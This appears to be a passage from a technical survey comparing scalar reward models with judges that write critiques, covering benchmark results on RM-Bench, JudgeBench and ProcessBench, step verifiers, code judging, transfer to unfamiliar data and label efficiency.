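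This claim is too strong as a general rule. J1, the judge from Whitehouse and colleagues, started from ordinary instruction-tuned Llama models, and its 70-billion-parameter version scores 82.7% on RM-Bench. RM-R1 also has a version built on an ordinary Qwen model, which was fine-tuned on other models' critiques before reinforcement learning. But a reasoning model is clearly a better starting point. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 built on an ordinary model scores 80.2% on RM-Bench math, while the version built on a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scores 91.8%. That difference is larger than the judge's math lead over the scalar model in the Nvidia experiment, so the starting model could account for the whole lead. Testing a scalar model built on Nemotron-Super would help settle the question.

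### One network with and without reasoning

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, avoid the problem of different starting points by using a single network that can judge with or without reasoning at test time. They first trained Qwen3 models on 20,000 preference pairs to name the better answer in their first token. They then used GRPO to train the same network to reason before its verdict whenever the prompt ended with the word "tie". Without reasoning, the network still reads both answers and gives a verdict, so the experiment isolates the effect of reasoning but does not test a scalar head.

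| Domain, 8B model | Verdict only | After reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat | 82.7% | 83.9% | +1.2 |
| RM-Bench math | 75.7% | 89.4% | +13.7 |
| RM-Bench code | 64.9% | 75.8% | +10.9 |
| RM-Bench safety | 93.1% | 94.5% | +1.4 |
| JudgeBench knowledge | 62.6% | 61.9% | −0.7 |
| JudgeBench reasoning | 58.6% | 77.6% | +19.0 |
| JudgeBench math | 78.4% | 82.1% | +3.7 |
| JudgeBench coding | 67.9% | 81.0% | +13.1 |

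These are the same domains in which judges lead scalar models elsewhere, so the writing probably causes much of that lead, though only the reasoning mode had the extra reinforcement learning. With the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning lowered accuracy on JudgeBench's knowledge questions from 63.6% to 58.0%. Even where reasoning helps on average, it makes some verdicts worse. Across all of JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter model was right only with reasoning in 180 cases and only with the quick verdict in 127.

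### What else moves the scores

Accuracy can differ more between base models than between the two kinds of reward model. With the same prompts and no training as judges, Qwen3.5-27B averages 83.9% on the three benchmarks in the Skill-RM comparison and Qwen3.5-9B averages 60.8%. A larger Qwen3.5 model, which has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion at a time, averages 76.1%, less than the 27B model.

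The amount of training data varies just as widely. The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million pairs, 1,300 times as many as the judge that Wu, Zhang and colleagues built on the same base model. Despite this gap, their JudgeBench scores are only one percentage point apart, at 73.4% for the scalar model and 72.4% for the judge.

Judges can also gain accuracy by averaging scores over several critiques, whereas rerunning a scalar model doesn't help because it returns the same score every time. In the Nvidia experiment, averaging over 32 critiques raised the best judge from 75.1% to 78.6% on JudgeBench. Its lead over the best scalar model grew from 1.4 points to 4.9, so most of the final lead came from averaging. On RM-Bench, averaging raised the best judge from 84.2% to 85.5%.

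JudgeBench counts a pairwise judge as correct only if it picks the better response in both orders, but not every paper applies this rule. J1's 60.0% follows it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues list that figure beside their own judge's 72.4%, which they calculated by scoring each order separately, for 700 verdicts on the 350 pairs. This method doubles the accuracy expected from random guessing.

RM-R1 shows how large such discrepancies can get. The Qwen team reports 78.8% on JudgeBench for the 32-billion-parameter version. Chen, Jiang and colleagues reran it with the answers in both orders, counting a pair as correct only if the model was right both times, and got 56.1%. This rule probably explains much of the drop, but it cannot easily explain all of it. A judge that is right 78.8% of the time in each order would fail on at most 42.4% of pairs under the rule, so it would still score at least 57.6%.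 The new run also used 620 pairs instead of 350, adding answers written by Claude.

A model's score on the same benchmark can differ between papers. The Reward Reasoning Model scores 73.1% on RM-Bench in the Qwen team's table, 84.0% in the table by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, and 85.4% in the Skill-RM comparison. Published RM-Bench scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet include 61.0% and 74.5%.

Some rankings depend on how the domain scores are averaged. RM-Bench normally weights its four domains equally, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues weight them by number of prompts, which gives math and safety more weight. They report 88.2% for their reasoning judge. With equal weights, it would score 85.9%, below RationaleRM's 87.1%.

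The Qwen team's JudgeBench column has the same problem. It lists RationaleRM at 82.0%, averaged over pairs, and GRAM-R² at 81.0%, averaged over domains. GRAM-R² would lead by 84.9% to 82.0% if both were averaged over pairs, but RationaleRM would lead by 85.1% to 81.0% if both were averaged over domains.

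## Catching errors in math and code

Writing a critique helps most in math and code, where a reader can often find an error by redoing the step that contains it. A language model passes every token through the same fixed number of layers, and a scalar head computes the score from the result at the last token. A scalar model therefore has to fit any chain of calculations in which each result feeds into the next within those layers. A model that writes a critique can include intermediate results in it and use them in later steps. A longer critique allows more steps, whereas a scalar verifier's computation is fixed, as Khalifa and colleagues point out.

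### A misread word problem

The cable-subscription problem described earlier is hard to grade without recalculating. The proposed solution applies the 20% discount to one $10 service instead of two. It calculates 10 × 0.8 = 8, then 10 + 8 = 18, then 60 − 18 = 42. All three calculations are correct, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. The judge has to go back to the problem and calculate the bundle's price: 10 + 10 = 20, and 20 × 0.8 = 16.

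The classifier that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained scores a solution in a single pass, and it gave 0.999 to a wrong solution that overlooked the word "each". Their critique-writing verifier wrote out both bundle calculations and gave the same solution an average score of 0.0015 across 32 critiques. Every critique must have rejected the solution, because a single confident "Yes" would have raised the average to about 0.03. The verifier was less consistent on a wrong solution that mixed up minutes and hours, but the classifier gave that solution 0.84.

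The paper's best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the test problems with one attempt each. When a 9-billion-parameter Gemma verifier picked among several attempts, the figure rose to 93.4%, higher than GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Current models solve nearly all such problems unaided.

Much of that rise probably came from having a verifier at all. The critique-writing verifier consistently beat the classifier on GSM8K, but the difference seems small on easy problems. On elementary math questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, Gemini scored 80.1% with one attempt, 90.6% when the classifier chose the answer and 91.1% when the critique-writing verifier chose it. The gap widened on more advanced questions.

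Training on better critiques produced better verifiers. On the string tasks, where a program wrote flawless critiques, best-of-N raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier could have achieved with the same solutions. On GSM8K, where Gemini wrote the critiques, reference solutions and several critiques per solution both improved the verifier. The gain from using several critiques did not come from voting, because Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues tested it with a verifier that wrote only one critique when grading.

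Gemini, with a judging prompt and 32 votes, did worse than the smaller Gemma verifiers trained on its critiques. The reference solutions and the verdict filter had made those critiques better than what Gemini could write unaided.

### Verifiers that check each step

Many later verifiers, called process reward models, judge each step of a solution separately. A scalar process reward model outputs a number for each step and is trained on steps labelled correct or incorrect, usually with binary cross-entropy. A generative process reward model writes a critique of each step before labelling it.

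ProcessBench, the usual test, uses math solutions at levels from grade school to olympiad. The verifier must name the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions (a) and on sound ones (b):

score = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that approves everything scores zero, because a, the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the first error, is zero. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report a case close to this in *GPRM*. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen math model, given only a judging prompt, approves 97.3% of the sound solutions in the OlympiadBench part but finds the first error in only 19.5% of the faulty ones, for a score of 32.5.

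Khalifa and colleagues compared a scalar verifier with one that writes critiques, using the same 14-billion-parameter base model for both step-checkers. They trained the scalar verifier on all of PRM800K, a public dataset with 712,000 step labels. They trained the critique-writing verifier, ThinkPRM, on 1,000 critiques covering about 8,000 of those labels, yet it scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench.

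The label counts exaggerate the difference in supervision between the two models, because a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote ThinkPRM's training critiques. ThinkPRM's base model could also already reason at length, though it was a poor judge before fine-tuning. It sometimes solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples mostly fixed these problems, so the examples probably taught the model more about how to do the task than about math.

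Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used no human step labels in *GenPRM*. From each step, they had a model complete the solution 32 to 128 times and measured how often it reached the right answer. They labelled a step wrong if it cut that success rate to less than 80% of its previous value. QwQ-32B then wrote a critique of every step and a short Python check, which a program ran. Zhao and colleagues discarded any solution where QwQ's verdicts disagreed with the labels, which removed about half the data and left 23,000 examples.

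These are ProcessBench scores from their comparison:

| Verifier | Kind | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Scalar | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Scalar | About 344,000 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | Scalar | Not known | 85.8 | 77.7 | 67.6 | 66.4 | 74.3 |
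| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Scalar | About 344,000 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM data, 7B | Verdict-only | 23,000 | 63.9 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| GenPRM-7B, one critique | Critique and code | 23,000 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight votes | Critique and code | 23,000 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |

Training on the same examples without the critiques and code lowered the score by 15 points. But the best scalar model of the same size scores less than a point below GenPRM with one critique, and scores higher on grade-school problems. GenPRM's clear lead comes from voting, which raises its score above that of a scalar model ten times its size.

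Label quality also matters a lot for the scalar models. The two 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifiers differ by 17 points. A language model judge helped filter the better one's training labels, much as generative judges helped label the data for Skywork-Reward-V2.

### Separating the critique from the training method

*StepWiser* (2025) trains several verifiers from the same base model on the same labels, varying their output and training method separately. The table gives their average scores on ProcessBench.

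| Version | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, supervised training | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict-only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Critique then verdict, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

For the larger model, replacing the classifier with a verdict-only judge trained by reinforcement learning added 12.2 points, and having the judge write a critique added another 12.6. For the smaller model, the critique added only 1.9. A small critique-writing model trained on a fixed set of filtered critiques, without reinforcement learning, scored 23.1, slightly below the classifier. The paper's explanation is that a critique draws on the base model's reasoning ability, which is greater in a stronger model.

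The best of these scores is far below the 73.5 that the better Qwen scalar verifier reached at 7 billion parameters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding a critique to a given recipe improves accuracy, but it doesn't show that verifiers that write critiques are more accurate than the best scalar ones.

The critique-writing verifier's advantage over the classifier was also much smaller in use, at two points in problems solved compared with 25 on ProcessBench. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions in chunks and tried again, up to five times, whenever the verifier rejected a chunk. Across two sets of math problems, the model solved an average of 57.4% by itself, 61.3% with the classifier and 63.3% with the critique-writing verifier.

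*SAPO* (2026) reports a similar mismatch with a very small model. Over several rounds of training, its verifiers got better at labelling steps while their best-of-N results got worse. *SAPO* concludes that best-of-N is an unreliable test of a step verifier. That conclusion is reasonable if the aim is to locate errors, but a developer who wants correct solutions should give more weight to the number of problems solved.

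### Reading ahead

A step verifier normally reads the solution only up to the step it is judging. GPRM, published in November 2026, also reads the later steps and its own verdicts on earlier ones. Reasoning models often try an idea and drop it when they notice a problem, so a step that looks like an error may be an exploratory step that the solution uses later. In a test by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, the verifier placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and 15.7% with them.

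GPRM scores 74.3 on ProcessBench with 4 billion parameters and 75.8 with 14 billion. The smaller version ties GenPRM-7B in the paper's table. The paper's headline gain of 5.4 points is over an older verifier, and the table omits Universal-PRM-7B, the scalar model that also scored 74.3. GPRM compares better on PRMBench, which also tests for faults such as redundant steps. The 4-billion-parameter version scores 73.9 there, compared with 67.4 for GenPRM-7B and 65.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

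OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model released in 2024, scores 87.9 on ProcessBench with only a judging prompt, higher than any of these specialised verifiers.

### Reading code and running it

Tests can settle whether a program works, but somebody has to write them. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing among eight programs when no tests exist, using contest problems from LiveCodeBench. CURE, which generates its own tests, runs the programs and keeps the one that passes most, reached 43.6%. The Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which only reads the programs, reached 37.7%.

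Zhu and colleagues then trained CodeScaler, a scalar model for code, with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Its training data came from programs that a model had written during reinforcement learning on 24,000 well-tested problems. They paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. A looser rule that accepted programs passing 80% of the tests gave worse results. CodeScaler selects programs about as well as test-based methods, with a tenth of the latency. A scalar model can evidently learn to judge code without writing or running anything, if its labels are strict enough.

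In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critique-writing judge with 1.7 billion parameters. It reads two programs, reasons about them and picks one. The program with the most wins over eight rounds is the final choice. The training labels come from tests, but the judge never runs code. Its choices solved an average of 58.0% of 131 LiveCodeBench problems across programs from four models, compared with 51.2% for a 7-billion-parameter scalar step verifier from Skywork. On BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, the judge almost tied with the verifier, at 35.9% to 35.2%.

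The LiveCodeBench lead comes mostly from one set of programs, written by DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. For most problems in that set, either every program worked or none did, so the choice of program mattered on only about 31 problems. The percentages imply that JURIST chose a working program on 28 of them and the scalar verifier on seven. Picking at random would have succeeded on about 16. A result so far below chance suggests that the scalar verifier had learned a preference that misled it on these programs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about scalar models trained for code, such as CodeScaler.

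Older judges were poor at this task with or without a critique. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that GPT-4 accepted 46% of correct Python functions and 35% of wrong ones. Asking it for a rationale made almost no difference on Java. The clearest evidence that reasoning helps with code still comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who ran the same network with and without reasoning.

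GenPRM provides the closest evidence on judges that run code themselves, although it checks math. With eight votes, versions trained to write only Python checks scored 64.2 on ProcessBench without running the code and 69.6 when the code was run. A version that wrote only critiques scored 78.8, and one that combined critiques with executed code scored 80.5. Running code is clearly useful to a verifier that writes no critique, but it adds little to one that does. Because the verifier also writes the check, it carries any misreading of the problem into the code. For example, if it overlooks the word "each", it may only check that 10 × 0.8 is 8, and the check will pass even though the problem requires a different calculation.

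### Checking a solution or solving the problem again

Reward models that write critiques may be solving the problem themselves and rejecting any answer that differs from their own, rather than checking the solution they were given. If so, writing a critique should not help on problems they can't solve.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, provide much of the evidence for this view. They had 15 general models judge one another's solutions in math, general knowledge and logical reasoning by writing critiques, and measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. On harder problems the judges rejected more correct solutions, while their success at rejecting wrong ones showed no clear trend. The judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and that answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of the critiques that rejected a correct solution to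 a hard problem.

A judge's own ability also mattered less on hard problems. Judges that solved more problems were steadily better at grading solutions to medium-difficulty problems, but on hard math problems grading accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) adds that verifiers tend to accept solutions that resemble their own, as one would expect if they grade by comparing a solution's answer with their own.

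We can use the ProcessBench results to check whether the advantage of writing a critique shrinks, but not those of Zhou and colleagues, who tested no scalar or verdict-only judges. The next table shows the score of a critique-writing judge minus that of a verdict-only judge built on the same base model. The GenPRM figures are for a single critique with code.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
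|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepWiser, 1.5B | +4.9 | +0.2 | +2.7 | −0.3 |
| StepWiser, 7B | +13.9 | +17.8 | +11.5 | +7.1 |
| GenPRM, 7B | +14.8 | +14.5 | +17.7 | +13.9 |

The smallest model solves about 45% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, and writing critiques helps it little except on grade-school math. The larger StepWiser model solves 73% of them and benefits at every level of difficulty, but least on Omni-MATH, where its scores are lowest. GenPRM starts from a model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and its gain hardly declines on harder problems. Critiques thus seem to stop helping roughly when problems become too hard for the judge itself to solve, as the sceptic would predict. But a judge that reasons well can still benefit from them on problems that are too hard for a scalar model. ThinkPRM, for example, outperformed its scalar counterpart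 mainly on the harder problems in MATH-500, at levels 3 to 5 out of 5.

Still, judging and solving are different skills. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a task can make a model worse at checking reasoning step by step even as it gets better at the task. JURIST suggests that a model can also judge well without much ability to solve. DeepSeek's programs included a working one for 46 of the 61 hard LiveCodeBench problems, and the percentages imply that the judge chose a working program for 45 of those 46. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well. JURIST's judge has only 1.7 billion parameters and almost certainly could not have written most of those programs. Comparing two programs may help the judge, because their differences show it where to look. The experiment also does not rule out that the judge learned superficial signs of a failing program.

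Errors are also harder to catch when a stronger model makes them. In Zhou and colleagues' math experiments, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. ProcessBench dates from 2024, so its scores probably overstate how well these verifiers would catch current models' errors.

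## Learning from less data and judging unfamiliar material

Supporters of critique-writing judges say these models need fewer labels than scalar models and judge out-of-distribution material better. A judge could have either strength without the other. Researchers can test label efficiency by training both kinds of reward model on growing shares of the same labels, and transfer by keeping the training data fixed and changing the test questions.

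### From one dataset to another

Mahan and colleagues tested transfer by training each of their Llama models on either UltraFeedback (general requests) or UltraInteract (math, code and logic). They then tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench. These are the results for UltraInteract, with 32 votes for the judges that write critiques:

| Model | UltraInteract (familiar) | RewardBench, reasoning |
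|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | About 94% | Below 50% |
| Verdict-only judge | About 94% | 70.8% |
| Critique-writing judge, trained with DPO | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Critique-writing judge, untrained | 68.8% | 76.6% |

The Bradley-Terry model's accuracy fell by more than 40 points between two sets of questions that both cover math and code, and ended up below chance. The verdict-only judge did better, but the original Llama model outperformed it on the RewardBench questions when asked for a critique.

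In RewardBench's other categories, the untrained judge scored highest, at 78.0%. The DPO judge scored 75.0%, and the models that write no critique did poorly. Training on UltraInteract therefore improved the DPO judge on new reasoning questions and lowered its score elsewhere by only three points. The DPO judge appears robust partly because it kept more of the language model's existing abilities than the models without critiques did.

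The differences were much smaller after training on UltraFeedback. The three trained models tied on familiar pairs, and on RewardBench the DPO judge led the verdict-only judge by three points, with the Bradley-Terry model behind both. That lead depends on voting, because with a single critique per pair the DPO judge scored 79.2% after its last round of training, about the same as the verdict-only judge. Voting can't explain the 16-point lead on reasoning questions, because 32 votes added only about five points to the RewardBench score of the judge trained on UltraInteract.

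One of the paper's examples shows the kind of rule that can carry over to unfamiliar material. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names the dolphin and the shark, and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge picks the longer list, citing its detail. The trained judge's critique notes that the short answer lacks detail, but the judge picks it because the user asked for two.

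### When the critiques come from elsewhere

A reward model that writes critiques may still judge unfamiliar material poorly. With each round of training, the judge trained on explanations written to justify the known answer got better on familiar pairs and worse on RewardBench. The table compares it with the DPO judge, which learned from its own critiques. Both judges trained on UltraInteract, and each score uses a single critique.

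| Round | Backward, UltraInteract | Backward, RewardBench | DPO, UltraInteract | DPO, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.3% | 67.0% | 82.2% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.2% | 60.3% | 84.7% | 76.3% |
| 3 | 90.4% | 58.2% | 85.6% | 74.4% |

A developer who checked only held-out pairs from UltraInteract would have chosen the backward judge. With voting over 32 critiques, the backward judge still scored only 58.2% on RewardBench, while the DPO judge rose to 79.2%, so the backward judge probably makes much the same mistakes every time.

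The source of the critiques may not be the only cause, because Mahan and colleagues also trained the backward judge with a learning rate 20 times as high as the others. Larger updates fit the training data faster but can overwrite more of what the language model knew, which fits the pattern in the table. Their runs with GPT-4's critiques are better evidence that the source matters, because they otherwise used the same recipe as the self-taught judge. A judge that learned from GPT-4's critiques throughout scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 77.1% for one that learned from its own.

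Human critiques can cause the same problem. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 12,000 human-written critiques from HelpSteer3. For Qwen3-4B, imitating these critiques left accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs at 72% but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 52.3% to 46.2%. Ordinary GRPO, which rewards the judge's own critiques for reaching the right verdict, raised RewardBench 2 accuracy to 62.3%.

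GRPO used 60,000 labeled pairs, so that comparison also changes the amount of data. A third judge removes this difference by using reinforcement learning on the same 12,000 examples. It wrote its own critiques, received extra reward for covering the human annotators' reasons, and scored 60.4%. The human critiques were evidently useful as a standard for grading the judge's own critiques, although copying them hurt performance. The effect of copying depends on the base model. For Gemma3-12B, it raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 44.1% to 52.9%, close to the 53.6% that reinforcement learning achieved with the same examples.

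### From easy problems to hard ones

Zhang and colleagues tested their math and string verifiers on problems that were similar to the training problems but harder. The string verifiers trained on lists of two to four words and then judged lists of five or six. The critique-writing verifier's near-perfect results, described earlier, come from these longer lists. Its critiques handle the words one at a time, so a longer list mostly requires more steps of the same kind.

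For math, the verifiers trained only on grade-school problems and then judged solutions to the competition problems in MATH-500. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 28% of these with one attempt each, and 44.6% when the critique-writing verifier chose among 32 solutions per problem. This verifier matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with only five solutions per problem.

That efficiency figure counts solutions sampled when the verifier is in use, not training labels. Both verifiers were trained on solutions to the same grade-school problems, and the critique-writing one was also trained on Gemini's critiques. Sampling fewer solutions doesn't necessarily reduce computation, because the critique-writing verifier normally writes 32 critiques of each one. Its advantage also shrinks to 2.5 times fewer solutions than the classifier under weighted voting, where the system adds up the verifier's scores for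 all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

In a solution to a competition problem that asks for the equation of a line, −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 is simplified to 3x/2 − 23/2 instead of 3x/2 − 13. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.83. The critique-writing verifier found the mistake by redoing the algebra in the critique that the paper prints, but its average score over 32 critiques was still 0.44. The same verifier was almost certain on the grade-school problem about streaming services. It catches errors less reliably in harder material, though it still did better than the classifier here.

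Zhang and colleagues also tested the verifiers on four math subjects from MMLU. The critique-writing verifier's lead was smallest on elementary mathematics, at half a point. For the other three subjects, the table shows the share of questions Gemini answered correctly when each verifier chose among its solutions, and when Gemini made a single attempt.

| Subject | Critique-writing verifier | Classifier | Lead in points | Single attempt |
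|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 76.1% | 74.8% | 1.3 | 52.2% |
| College mathematics | 56.1% | 53.0% | 3.1 | 47.6% |
| Abstract algebra | 53.5% | 50.0% | 3.5 | 37.9% |

The lead grows as the subjects get further from the training data, but it is still modest. The college mathematics and abstract algebra sets have only 100 questions each, so the gains amount to three or four questions. On college mathematics, even a single critique could beat the classifier, so voting doesn't fully explain the lead. The subjects are also unfamiliar only relative to the verifier's own training. The underlying Gemma models had almost certainly been trained on a good deal of advanced math already, and writing a critique gives a model more opportunity to use it.

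### Sensitivity to wording

A reward model can also fail on familiar content in unfamiliar words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied this with theory and experiments. Their main subject is the implicit reward model, which has no scalar head and writes no verdict. It scores an answer y to a prompt x by how much more probable training has made it:

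r(x, y) = β × log(P(y | x) / P₀(y | x))

P is the trained model's probability, P₀ is the starting model's, and β is a constant. The same quantity appears inside the DPO loss. Implicit and scalar reward models can share a base model, training pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss, in which case they differ only in how they compute the reward.

The theory asks how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other answer. For a scalar model whose hidden states stay fixed, the change is approximately

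change in score = η × w × h · (h₊ − h₋)

Here η is the learning rate and w is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome. The hidden states of the new, chosen and rejected answers are h, h₊ and h₋, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose h₊ is (1, 0), h₋ is (0, 1), and a paraphrase of the chosen answer has the hidden state h = (0.9, 0.2). Then h · (h₊ − h₋) is 0.7, so the paraphrase's score rises too, even if it shares no words with the chosen answer.

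Training an implicit model changes the probabilities of particular tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely at some point in an answer leaves less for "certainly". Training can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token answers and fixed hidden states, an implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training answers, however long training runs. A scalar model can rank these pairs correctly if the hidden states are well organised.

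A small experiment confirmed the prediction. The models learned to prefer answers such as "A truthful reply is yes" to answers such as "My judgement: no". On reworded versions, the implicit models were right about 2% of the time and the scalar models 100%. Verdict-only judges also generalised perfectly. Their score is always the probability of "Yes", so the output token stays the same whatever words the answer uses, and only the hidden state changes the score.

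The larger experiments used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a set of math solutions. For UltraFeedback, "reworded" refers to test answers that GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. For RewardMATH, it refers to the math questions in RewardBench. The scores are averages over six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar | Verdict-only | Implicit |
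|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Familiar | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New domain (math and code) | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Reworded | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New domain (chat and code) | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

Replacing the scalar head with a verdict token brings no consistent gain in robustness here. The pairwise verdict-only judges described earlier beat scalar models by about six points on RewardBench, but they took both answers as input, while these judges grade one at a time. This supports the idea that the earlier gain came from judging both answers together.

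The implicit model led by ten points on math and code after training on UltraFeedback. Sensitivity to wording explains failures on reworded answers, but it evidently doesn't make a model worse at every kind of unfamiliar material. Razin and colleagues do not establish what caused the lead.

Their experiments included no written critiques. The final verdict of a critique-writing judge should behave like that of a verdict-only judge, since it is also a fixed token. But fine-tuning raises the probability of the critique's particular words, much as it does in an implicit model. This may be one reason judges that imitate someone else's critiques can transfer badly.

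### How many labels a judge needs

Comparisons between papers suggest that critique-writing judges can work with far fewer labels than scalar models. One judge built on Qwen3-8B nearly matched a scalar model trained on 1,300 times as many pairs, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, varied the number of labels within one experiment. Their model, Critic-RM, writes a critique and then scores the answer with a scalar head, like the model of Ankner and colleagues. It needs no stronger teacher, because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct serves as both the base model and the source of the critiques:

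1. For each answer in a labeled pair, the model writes ten critiques, each with a grade from 1 to 10.
2. If the chosen answer's average grade is not higher than the rejected one's, the pair is discarded.
3. The model improves the remaining critiques, either by summarising several into one or by grading them and keeping the best two.
4. Training minimises λ × (critique loss) + (1 − λ) × (Bradley-Terry loss). In the first pass through the data λ is 1, so the model only learns to write critiques. In the second pass λ falls steadily to 0.1, which shifts the weight to scoring.

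The schedule addresses a conflict between learning to write critiques and learning to score. Critique writing benefits from repeated training on varied examples, but a scalar head tends to overfit after more than one pass over the data. Using a constant λ or learning to score first gave worse results.

Yu and colleagues trained Critic-RM and a standard scalar model on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the labels. Critic-RM had the higher RewardBench accuracy at every size, and they report that it surpassed the scalar model with only 10% of the labels. If they mean the scalar model trained on all the labels, Critic-RM needed only a tenth as many labels to do better.

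The judge's starting point explains much of this. The same Llama model scores 84.0% on RewardBench when prompted to act as a judge, without any labels from this dataset, while the scalar model reaches 86.4% with all of them. A new scalar head needs labels just to match what the language model can already express in words. As with the step verifier that learned from about 8,000 labels, the label count leaves out what the model had already learned.

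The full-data results also include three tests outside the training distribution. CrossEval's tasks often combine abilities such as coding and tool use, QA Feedback covers answers to questions, and SHP draws on Reddit. All the models in the table except the prompted judge were trained on the same preference pairs.

| Model (Llama-3.1-70B) | RewardBench | CrossEval | QA Feedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
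| Prompted judge, untrained | 84.0% | 71.8% | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Scalar | 86.4% | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Method of Ankner and colleagues | 87.6% | 72.0% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 89.6% | 73.0% | 60.4% | 67.9% |
| Critic-RM, best-ranked critiques | 90.5% | 74.7% | 60.2% | 66.2% |

Critic-RM leads the scalar model by three to four points on RewardBench and by about 2.5 points on average across the other three tests, so its advantage extends to unfamiliar material but is no larger there. More than half of the RewardBench gain comes from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to about 94%. The scalar model scores below the untrained judge on CrossEval and QA Feedback, which again suggests that scalar training can weaken a model's general judgment. These results come from a single base model, and a smaller one might write critiques too poor to learn from.

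A scalar model can also benefit from critiques that another model writes. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, added critiques from a language model to the scalar model's input and found that good ones improved both its accuracy and its data efficiency. When Yu and colleagues retrained this design on their own data, it scored 87.3% on RewardBench, less than a point above the plain scalar model. Some of the reduction in labels needed therefore comes from reading a critique, even when another model wrote it.

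Human critiques can also reduce the number of labeled pairs needed to train a judge. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a Qwen3-4B judge trained on 12,000 pairs with human critiques averaged 65.9% over seven benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO needed 60,000 labeled pairs to reach the same average. With Gemma3-12B, the judge trained on the smaller set averaged 66.6%, compared with 67.4% for ordinary GRPO on the larger one.

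EnGRICH itself combines both kinds of data. A helper model learns from the 12,000 human critiques to list the key points that a critique of a given pair should cover. It then checks the judge's critique and counts the points that are right (m), missing (u) and wrong (e). A right verdict earns

reward = 1 + λ × 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where λ sets how much the critique counts. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the critique. With the same 60,000 labels as ordinary GRPO, the average rose from 65.9% to 69.2% for Qwen and from 67.4% to 70.3% for Gemma. When Li and colleagues kept the labels fixed and increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, accuracy climbed steadily, so the reasons contain information that the labels lack. They trained no scalar model on this data. An annotator also takes longer to write a reason than to pick an answer, so a judge that needs fewer pairs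 may not need less human work.

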